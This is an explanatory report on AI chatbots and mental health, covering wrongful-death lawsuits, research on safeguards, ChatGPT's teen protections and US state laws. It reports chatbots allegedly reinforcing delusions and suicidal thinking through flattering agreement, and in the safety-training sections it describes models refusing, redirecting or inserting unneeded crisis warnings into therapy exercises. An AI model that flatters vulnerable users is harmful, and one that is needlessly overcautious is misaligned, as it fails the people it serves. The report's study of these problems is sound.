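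Diel and colleagues were still citing OpenAI's October 2025 figures in August 2026, and they note that nobody outside the company has verified them. OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would change. An increase from one year to the next could therefore reflect better detection.

### What the lawsuits allege

Most of the lawsuits over deaths are against two companies. One is Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her teenage son. Her claims included wrongful death and negligence, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to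 ABC 17 News. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability. The cases settled before any trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the teenager's death.

The other company is OpenAI. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, says it filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. The case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. More suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court consolidated 12 of the suits in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the cases. Five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

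The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by December. Not all of them involve a death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

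The Focal's report concerns the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas unprompted and romanticized death. It also alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

Much of the legal argument in the coordinated cases is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The families say that ChatGPT's design is defective because it puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would affect how the families can sue, but would not establish what caused the deaths.

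| Cases | Main allegation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and four others against Character.AI and Google | Chatbots contributed to suicides or psychological harm among young people | Settled in January |
| 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT reinforced delusions or suicidal thinking | Pending in San Francisco |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April |
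| Nine states against OpenAI | The company made unfounded claims about safety | Filed in June and October |

None of these cases has yet produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death or an illness. In April, a federal judge let one of them continue because parallel proceedings in a state court would not resolve all its claims, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

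The states' suits against OpenAI depend less on what caused any one death than on whether the company's statements were true. Florida sued in June, and eight attorneys general sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight new suits mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, especially in what it told parents. They cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples.

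Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, and headlines connected the filing with the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. The bankruptcy is not evidence that the allegations were true, because a company can run out of money over claims that it might have defeated in court.

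The bankruptcy is relevant to another harm that Diel and colleagues list, the sudden loss of a chatbot someone depends on. They describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, after it shut down. Users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Character.AI's users may avoid this, because the company announced in early December that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

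### Why counting cases can't show cause

Each of these deaths is a tragedy, but a list of them can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. More than a billion people use AI, and some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect at all. With N users and an ordinary rate r, the number to expect is

expected deaths = N × r

The world suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. Among a billion chatbot users, that rate would mean 90,000 deaths a year, or about 1,700 a week. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because suicide rates vary with age, sex and country, and chatbot users are not a random sample. But it would almost certainly be in the tens of thousands. Many of these people would have used a chatbot in their last weeks, and some would have written to it about their despair. Journalists and lawyers could therefore find hundreds of distressing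 transcripts even if chatbots had never made anyone's condition worse.

The same arithmetic shows that a real effect could go unnoticed. If using chatbots multiplied the risk by a factor R, the change would be

extra deaths = N × r × (R − 1)

A 1% increase in risk (R = 1.01) would mean 900 extra deaths a year, and a 1% decrease would mean 900 fewer. Suicide rates shift from year to year for many other reasons, so national statistics probably wouldn't show either change.

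So the argument doesn't show that the companies are blameless. Nor does comparing 33 lawsuits with 90,000 expected deaths show that chatbots are safe, because the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how many people were harmed. A lawsuit requires a death or injury, a transcript and a family willing to spend years in court. Many bereaved families never see the conversations, and few of those who do will find a lawyer.

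Delusions and depression also occur without chatbots, so cases among users don't by themselves show that chatbots caused them. Some people develop a first psychosis every week, and many of them now have ChatGPT on their phones. Some people also get worse in any trial, as about 6% to 8% did in the one by Luettgau and colleagues. To find out whether chatbots add to these numbers, researchers would have to compare similar people who use chatbots differently.

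### What a single transcript can show

Even without knowing the base rate, we can sometimes find out what went wrong in one case. People die in hospitals every day, but an inquiry can still establish that one patient died because a nurse gave ten times the prescribed dose. The investigators don't need to show that the hospital's death rate went up, because they have a chart with the dose and the time and know what the drug does.

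A transcript can serve as part of such a chart and provide details about a case that a national statistic can't. For example, Dana, the invented user with psychosis, kept seeing a gray van. If her messages showed that she had dismissed the van as a coincidence until the chatbot suggested a diary, and that she later quoted the diary as proof, the chatbot's part in her delusion would be fairly clear. The transcript would also show whether the chatbot had advised her to talk to her doctor, or had agreed that her family couldn't be trusted.

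The comparison with a drug overdose is limited because doctors know what ten times the dose will do, but nobody knows how strongly a sentence from a chatbot affects someone who is psychotic or suicidal. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that flattering replies can make people less willing to apologize, which gives some support to the general idea that agreement changes people. But Diel and colleagues found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms. A transcript can therefore make it convincing that a chatbot caused harm without showing that the person would have been well if the chatbot had replied differently.

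The quoted passages also depend on who selects them. Plaintiffs quote the replies that help their case, and a company's lawyers will look for every time the chatbot recommended a helpline. In the Habib case, the father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The count doesn't show whether the son or the chatbot introduced the words, or what was said around them. The full log could show this, and could also confirm or refute the allegation that ChatGPT brought up dark ideas unprompted.

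Courts can obtain chat logs that researchers can't. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked and give copies of his chats to her lawyers. The order was temporary and was not a finding that ChatGPT had harmed her. Similar orders in the wrongful-death cases could let outside experts read entire conversations from start to finish, which might teach them more about how a crisis develops than any scenario-based test has.

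One well-documented case would be enough to show that a certain kind of failure can happen and to justify fixing it, but not to show how many people it affects each year.

### Benefits leave fewer records

Individual cases of benefit are also on record, including two in the Ash audit. One user's urge to cut went away, and another got crisis resources after writing in a private code. These cases need the same caution as the harmful ones because an urge to self-harm, for example, often passes without help.

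The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* summarizes a panel discussion in which the panel thought that chatbots were probably harming people, but that nobody could measure how much. The panel also credited ChatGPT and Gemini with responding quickly when people disclose distress and sharing reliable resources. Diel and colleagues, who focus on harm, also note that some users experience a bond with a chatbot as positive and that it can do them good.

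Harm is much more likely than benefit to leave a record. A man whose delusions get worse may end up in hospital, where a doctor records it, and a death may lead to a lawsuit and news reports. If a chatbot persuades a frightened student to wake her roommate for help, she has no claim to file and may never mention it to anyone, and researchers who search for "adverse events" won't find her case.

This makes it hard to judge the overall effect. OpenAI's figures imply that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT persuaded one in 1,000 of them to tell somebody, 1,200 people a week would be closer to getting help. If it pushed one in 10,000 closer to acting, it would endanger 120 people a week. Nobody has measured either share, and lawsuits could reveal only some of the people endangered.

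## Which safeguards can be built into the product, and do they work?

Developers can make chatbots safer, even though nobody knows how often chatbots harm people. They can change how a model replies, check messages for signs of danger, restrict who uses the product and for how long, or bring in another person. Detailed clinical instructions and automatic checks on replies have made chatbots safer in tests, though few of those tests involved people seeking help. There is hardly any evidence that alerts to parents work.

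*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built tools, published up to July 2025. Developers of 12 tools had fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on chosen examples such as therapy transcripts. Nine studies reported giving the model written instructions. Fewer tools had filters that screened messages, or drew their answers from an expert-approved library. Most had no staff monitoring the conversations, and only two studies had a formal process for recording adverse events.

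The reviewers say that tools with several layers of protection seemed to do better than simpler ones. This is plausible, but the studies tested different tools on different people, and a tool can look safe because nobody counted its failures. A fair test would run the same tool with and without the safeguard. The review describes one result of roughly this kind, in which clinicians preferred the tool Limbic Care with its extra layer of software. But they rated its rapport with users and overall performance, which aren't the same as safety. The review doesn't report how many safeguards studies have shown to work.

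### Instructions and training

The easiest safeguard to add is a set of instructions that the developer includes in every conversation. Their content seems to matter, since SAFE-Teen's specific instructions cut failures, while the general ones Luettgau and colleagues tested had no clear effect. HopeBot, one of the tools in the review, had instructions for running a depression questionnaire, but it answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance.

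*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested what such instructions need to contain. Eight models each answered about 3,200 social-media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm under four conditions: with nothing added, with a label describing the post's content, with a protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both the label and the protocol. The protocol set out three levels of concern. For a crisis, it told the model to put immediate safety first, give crisis resources and connect the person with someone they trust. An automated judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

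When neither the label nor the protocol was added, the judge found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies to posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, depending on the model. The label alone increased the share of faulty replies for four of the eight models and significantly reduced it for none. The protocol alone significantly reduced the share in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). With both the protocol and the label, the share fell in all 24, to between 1.9% and 3.3% on the Reddit posts.

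Telling a model that someone is in danger is not enough. On one set of posts, a label that marked the danger without guidance on how to respond raised the share of Gemma 3 27B's replies with inaccurate information from 14% to 63%. The errors included unnecessary advice to escalate and dubious or irrelevant sources of help.

These are large improvements for a safeguard that requires almost no resources. But each test was a single post and a single reply, so we don't know whether the protocol would still guide a model after 50 messages. The people who wrote the posts didn't see the replies. The judge's checklist also reflects ideas similar to the protocol's about what a good reply contains, which probably raised the scores.

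Developers can also train the desired behavior into the model. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of Qwen 3.5 27B trained to refuse harmful requests while offering support. It almost always refused and pointed to outside help. But it was much less safe than the original model when given manipulative requests on subjects outside the five it was trained on. A company that trains its chatbot to handle suicide better therefore needs to retest it on other subjects.

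### When caution does harm

Safety training may also make a chatbot worse at therapy. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, using prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient describes a traumatic memory aloud as if it were happening now, and learns through practice that the distress is bearable. A therapist who keeps interrupting to soothe the patient can undo this lesson by teaching them to escape the memory.

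The researchers took 250 moments from computer-generated therapy sessions and asked four models to write the therapist's next line. In one, a client relives a car crash, frozen in the path of oncoming traffic. A reply that follows the treatment only asks for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 122B told the client they were safe in the room and should breathe slowly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite added advice about emergency services and crisis lines.

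Three automated judges scored the replies and flagged 274 cases in which a model had inserted unneeded crisis resources into an exercise. Only two of these cases came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as an ongoing emergency. When one client recalled a hostage-taking, Gemini advised following the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

A second experiment used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which the therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought. The researchers made 29 harder versions by adding a mention of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to an exercise about something like housework or sleep. Sonnet then added a safety message in 31% of cases, up from 0.7%, which the researchers counted as interference. But many therapists would want to check on a client who had just mentioned hurting themselves, and a chatbot loses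 points on VERA-MH for not asking, so the two tests can score the same message in opposite ways.

The paper's evidence is also weaker than its title suggests. Suhas and colleagues didn't compare models with and without safety training, so some of the bad replies may come from poor knowledge of exposure therapy rather than from safety training. Qwen and Gemini did badly in the first experiment but were almost unaffected by the harder versions in the second, which is odd if both experiments measure the same effect of training. No clinicians scored the replies, and the automated judges disagreed widely. One gave an average of 0.52 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, and another gave 0.90. The paper reports a collapse in quality at the highest level of risk, but only six of the 250 moments were at that level. It also gives two different scores for Sonnet on those six, 0.72 and 0.33.

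Still, the experiment shows that a good safeguard in one product can be a bad one in another. If someone types to ChatGPT that headlights are coming straight at them, it should check whether they are in danger. A tool built for exposure therapy should treat the same message as a description of a memory, but it would also need some way to detect when a client in an exercise is no longer recounting a memory and is in real trouble.

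*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious answers about health can also harm people with OCD or anxiety. It is a position paper with a small test, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the argument makes sense for Tom, the invented user who fears he has hit a cyclist. If a chatbot tells him he could always call the police to be sure, it gives him something new to check.

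A cautious model may also change the subject. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental-health professionals experience refusals, counts a polite redirection as a refusal if it doesn't give the person what the situation calls for. By that definition, a reply containing only a helpline number can be a refusal. Phi-4-mini, the model that refused most often in the study by Goel and colleagues, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts. The clinicians' protocol reduced both its refusals and its faults, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between safety and engagement.

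### Replacing a worrying reply

Another approach is to check each reply before the user sees it. The experimental successor to Woebot, a scripted chatbot, first screened the user's message, then looked for an answer in an approved library, and finally checked the reply for content such as self-harm or hate. When a user mentioned suicide or self-harm, another tool in the review bypassed ChatGPT and sent a prewritten message with crisis lines.

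Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether changing one message can stop a conversation from getting worse. They found the first reply in each selected SIM-VAIL conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior. They made two copies of the conversation, changed one message in one copy, and let the same chatbot continue both.

In the first experiment, researchers rewrote the message that preceded the chatbot's worrying reply so that the simulated user sounded calmer. The chatbot's new reply was much safer than the original. This helps explain what causes bad replies, but it isn't a safeguard, because a company can't rewrite what a distressed person has typed.

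In the second experiment, the researchers kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's worrying reply with a calmer one. The chatbot's next reply was safer, and the difference was still there five turns later, with no clear sign of fading. The estimated difference across those turns was 0.41, apparently in points on the ten-point scale. That is a modest gain, but it came from changing one message out of many. The result suggests that a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. If it has helped Dana, the invented user with psychosis, plan a diary of van sightings, it is more likely to help her analyze the entries.

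The experiments covered 482 conversations, all with simulated users, so we don't know whether a calmer reply would have calmed a real person. The researchers also chose the moment to intervene by looking back at finished conversations, while a product would have to recognize it during the conversation. They propose software that scores every turn and rewrites a reply when the risk starts to rise. Luettgau and colleagues used a simpler filter of this type with real people, but didn't run a comparison without it. These checks also make users wait a little longer for each answer and may replace good replies that only look worrying.

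### Missed crises and false alarms

Any software that looks for danger will miss fewer crises if it is set to be more sensitive, but it will also raise more false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are planning suicide. The percentage is OpenAI's figure for users who show explicit signs of this. The detection rates below are invented to show what happens when a company changes the detection setting.

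| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people at risk that it flags | 95% | 70% |
| Share of everyone else that it flags | 2% | 0.1% |
| People at risk found | 1,425 | 1,050 |
| People at risk missed | 75 | 450 |
| False alarms | 19,970 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | 51% |

The last row comes from this formula, where b is the share of users at risk, s is the share of them that the software flags, and f is the share of other users that it flags:

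share of alarms that are real = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

The sensitive setting finds 375 more people at risk, with about 51 extra false alarms for each of them. Whether that is worth it depends on what an alarm does. A banner with a helpline number briefly irritates a user who doesn't need it, so 51 unnecessary banners seem acceptable to reach one more person in danger, but 51 unnecessary police visits would not be. A company can therefore use a sensitive setting for the banner and a stricter one for contacting anyone other than the user.

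Some products do more than show a banner. When Clare R, one of the tools in the review, detected a safety concern, it directed the user to crisis services and blocked further use of the app. With the sensitive setting in the example, blocking use would lock out 14 people who were not in danger for every one who was. It could also cut someone off just as they had started to talk.

The same software can be far more useful in a clinic. If 10% of patients were at risk, 84% of alarms from the sensitive setting would be real. So a company that reports its detector's accuracy among patients can't promise the same accuracy among the general public.

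### Clinicians who review the alarms

Trained staff can sort real alerts from false ones. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Spring Health describe a two-week pilot of the company's chatbot with 125 American adults who had at least mild anxiety or depression. Software monitored every conversation for signs that someone might harm themselves, harm others or be harmed. The researchers set it to be highly sensitive, and clinicians reviewed each alert within two hours.

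Ten people (8%) triggered an alert. Five alerts were about possible harm to self, two about harm to others and three about harm from others. The clinicians decided that none required a phone call. The self-harm alerts came from people who mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack or the loss of a loved one, or who described a risk factor such as feeling like a burden.

The pilot shows that a team can keep up with alerts from 125 people, but not that the software catches crises, because the researchers had excluded anyone with thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. They also don't report reading the unflagged conversations, where any missed crises would be.

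At a rate of ten alerts in two weeks from 125 people, 100,000 similar users would trigger 4,000 alerts a week. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 17 full-time clinicians, and more to cover nights and weekends. People who use a general-purpose chatbot mainly for recipes would trigger fewer alerts each, but there are far more of them. Even a two-hour response may be too late for someone in immediate danger, so the chatbot still has to give crisis resources straight away.

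Clinicians in the Therabot trial went further and supervised all of the chatbot's replies. They stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. This was the most thorough human oversight in the review, but Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could provide it at scale. Therabot's good results came from the chatbot and clinicians together, so they don't show how well the software would work alone.

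### Time limits, memory and stated uncertainty

SIM-VAIL's conversations got riskier as they went on, which is a reason to limit long sessions. A product could remind users to take a break or, more strictly, set a fixed limit. Starting a new conversation might also help, because the chatbot would no longer have its earlier bad replies to build on. But none of the studies described here compared people with and without such a limit. A limit could also leave someone alone in the middle of a crisis, or send them to another chatbot with fewer safeguards.

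Memory involves a similar trade-off. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversations might notice that a student is sleeping less each night and has stopped seeing friends. It might also bring back a delusion that she had begun to doubt. As a compromise, the chatbot could remember warning signs but not its own interpretations of them, although nobody appears to have tested this.

A tool can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. TeaBot, which helps people examine distorted thoughts, can do this when it can't confidently identify the type of distortion. This safeguard works only if a tool's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. It wouldn't work for the Japanese family-advice system, whose confidence stayed near 0.85 whether its labels were right or wrong. A cutoff of 0.8 would let nearly every mistake through, and one of 0.9 would block nearly every answer.

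Many tools in the review also included a disclaimer that they were not a replacement for therapy. This is honest and easy to add, but it may have little effect, just as an AI label didn't protect people from flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### What ChatGPT offers in late 2026

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so its safeguards reach more people than those of any purpose-built tool. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, lists the features from OpenAI's help pages and reports how they performed in tests. OpenAI's Japanese-language announcement *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) describes a separate feature for adults.

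| Feature | Who it is for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Teenagers | Reduces sensitive content, and the teenager can't turn it off |
| Reminders | Teenagers | May suggest a break and say that ChatGPT is an AI tool |
| Quiet Hours | Parents with a linked account | Block use at times the parent chooses |
| Safety notifications | Parents with a linked account | Alert the parent in "limited high-risk situations" |
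| Age prediction | All accounts | Estimates age from activity times, topics, stated age and other signals |
| Trusted Contact | Adults | May notify one person the user has chosen |

OpenAI has since widened the reasons for contacting parents. In July, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company would also tell linked parents when a teenager broke its rules on violence. The August launch added notifications about eating disorders.

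The Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked. For example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. But it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent's account. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts.

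OpenAI disputes these results. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that linking two accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing took place before linking had finished. The Institute thinks the alerts depend on an account's history. Either explanation would account for the testers getting alerts from old accounts but not from new ones. Someone could test which is right by linking a new account, waiting a few days, and then sending one explicit message. In either case, a parent who links the accounts because they are worried about their child that night may not get an alert.

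OpenAI also says that it showed crisis lines to under-18s more often during the test period. That doesn't contradict the Institute, because referrals can rise while ChatGPT still misses a quarter of the people who need one. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. Any resulting bias would presumably have favored OpenAI.

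All of these protections depend on knowing that the user is a teenager. The Institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never moved the accounts to the teenage version over many days of testing. OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals, which can take up to two weeks, and provides some extra protection in the meantime. Waiting helps avoid treating an adult as a child because of one joke, but it can also leave a 13-year-old in distress without the full teenage protections during that time.

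### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult name a friend, relative or caregiver. If the company's software detects a possible serious risk of self-harm and trained reviewers agree, the company may notify the contact. The human review should remove many false alarms, and the user has agreed to the notifications and chosen who receives them.

The feature's weakness is that people have to set it up first. When reporters tried it in September for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT never mentioned it to a new user. When the reporters asked about it directly, ChatGPT at first suggested they were thinking of a different app. The feature was in the settings but did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

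Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had been suicidal, and they liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, pointed out that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden to others. These people may be the least willing to name a contact. OpenAI has not published evidence on whether notifying a contact gets the user help, and without adoption figures we can't tell how many people the feature could reach.

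### When a parent gets the alert

Most of these safeguards are designed to detect a crisis, so they don't help with an ordinary family quarrel. Leah's father, who punished her for coming home late, isn't in danger and wouldn't trigger them. It would be more useful to instruct the chatbot to ask him what Leah might say about that night. The results with the clinicians' protocol suggest that specific instructions like this could work, but nobody has published a similar test for family advice. The instruction would also need an exception for abuse.

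Parental alerts are harder to get right. Suppose that Amira and Joe, both 15, each tell a chatbot that they have been cutting themselves. Amira's mother had no idea, and the alert leads her to lock away the razor blades and call a doctor. Joe cuts himself because his stepfather hits him. His stepfather linked the accounts, so he receives the alert and learns that Joe has been talking to the chatbot.

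Spring Health's detector has a separate category for harm from others, so a product could send these cases to trained reviewers before anyone contacts the home. If Joe had mentioned being hit, the reviewers could involve a child-protection service or another adult instead of contacting the home. But in the pilot, all three alerts about harm from others turned out to be ordinary conflict or precaution. A product that withheld alerts whenever a teenager complained about a parent would sometimes keep a loving parent from learning that their child was in danger. Both approaches also depend on Joe mentioning his stepfather, which he may never do.

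Letting teenagers help choose who gets the alert might avoid part of this problem. OpenAI gives adults that choice through Trusted Contact, while a teenager's alert goes to whichever parent linked the account. When a family sets up the account, the teenager could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and learn what would trigger a message and what it would reveal. A controlling parent could still interfere with the choice. Teenagers who dislike the arrangement can also open a secret account and register it as an adult's.

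## What do laws, regulators and professional bodies require?

Companies chose most of the safeguards described so far and could drop them, but a growing number of US states require some of them by law. These laws mainly make companies tell users that they are talking to an AI, respond to signs of suicide risk, protect minors, or leave therapy to licensed professionals. Very few require evidence that a tool helps anyone. Medical-device rules do, but only for products whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat an illness.

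Two hypothetical products show what the rules cover. One is a parenting chatbot that advises on tantrums and bedtimes and remembers what a parent told it last week. The other is a general-purpose chatbot that a man with depression uses every night as his therapist, although the company never offered it as one.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. The operator must also publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

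From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The count will not include people at risk whom the chatbot missed. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but these are for detecting risk, not for assessing whether the chatbot helps its users.

New York defines an "AI companion" more narrowly, as a system that simulates a human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). Since November 5, 2025, operators have had to disclose that the companion is an AI and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, as Mitrani explains in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Users must also see a reminder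 at the start of each session and every three hours, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

The depressed man's chatbot probably falls under California's law. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) expects that law to cover many general-purpose models because it defines systems by what they can do rather than by their purpose. New York's law is less likely to apply because it covers only systems that ask unprompted questions about feelings, which a general-purpose chatbot may never do. It also excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

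A parenting chatbot could count as a companion under California law if a lonely parent can confide in it regularly. To count as one in New York, it would also have to ask, unprompted, how the parent was feeling. Its developer could probably avoid the New York law by removing those questions, even if parents still depended on the tool.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026. New laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Oregon and Rhode Island require chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or similar crises and respond appropriately, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets people sue for $1,000 per violation. Washington's law takes effect the same day, according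 to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### Protection of minors

When an operator knows that a user is a minor, California also requires it to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, they can miss a child who registers as an adult, as can ChatGPT's own protections for teenagers. ZwillGen expects many operators to learn users' ages from app stores, which another California law requires to pass on age information.

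Manatt Health describes stricter rules in Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Connecticut and Oregon. Depending on the state, these require more frequent disclosures, content restrictions, parental tools or limits on features that keep young people talking. From January 2027, New York's Safe by Design Act will require companies to check users' ages before giving them access to AI companions.

California's extra duties protect children only when they are the users. If a mother asks the parenting chatbot how to punish her son, none of the three duties applies, because she is the user.

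The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of a counselor, psychologist or social worker. School staff may use AI to assist them under a state policy, which must include a way to examine the AI's "accuracy and efficacy". This is one of the few mentions in state law of whether the technology works.

### Therapy only from licensed professionals

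Illinois has one of the broadest bans on AI therapy. The General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions.

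The Act exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. The parenting chatbot probably qualifies if its maker sells it as advice on bedtimes, but not if its advertising promises to treat a child's anxiety. The general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because its maker doesn't claim to offer therapy, but the Act's definition of therapy includes a service that "improves" mental health, which could cover almost any comforting conversation. A court would have to decide how broadly to read that definition.

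Nevada's wording is clearer on this point. It bans AI that a company has "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental-health care if a person provided it. A general-purpose chatbot seems to fall outside that ban, even if someone regularly uses it as a therapist. But its maker would still break the law by programming it to claim or imply that it can provide professional care. The ban doesn't cover ordinary parenting advice, but it would cover a program designed to treat a child's behavioral disorder.

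Both laws therefore affect purpose-built tools most. They keep products like Therabot off the market, even though Therabot's trial was promising. The depressed man can keep using his general-purpose chatbot, at least in Nevada, because nobody designed it for therapy.

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots this year, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Tennessee's law is much narrower than the Illinois ban, since it prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as qualified mental-health professionals. Manatt Health reports that Colorado also stops insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI performs.

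States may be able to use existing law against chatbots that claim false credentials. In May, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that one of the company's chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and invented a license number. The state is seeking an order to stop this without first having to prove that a patient was hurt. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health published its summer overview.

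### Which state laws require evidence

Utah comes closest to asking companies for evidence. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) defines a "mental health chatbot" as one that holds therapy-like conversations and that the supplier says, or "a reasonable person would believe", can provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. The reasonable-person test could cover a general-purpose chatbot that seems to offer therapy, whatever its terms of use say. The parenting chatbot would fall outside the definition unless it also appeared to treat a condition such as the parent's depression.

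Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is an AI before first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever a user asks. They may not sell users' conversations. The law also gives them a defense against certain charges under the state's professional-licensing law, but only if they have filed and followed a written policy that involves licensed therapists in development and provides for regular, objective reviews of "safety, accuracy, and efficacy".

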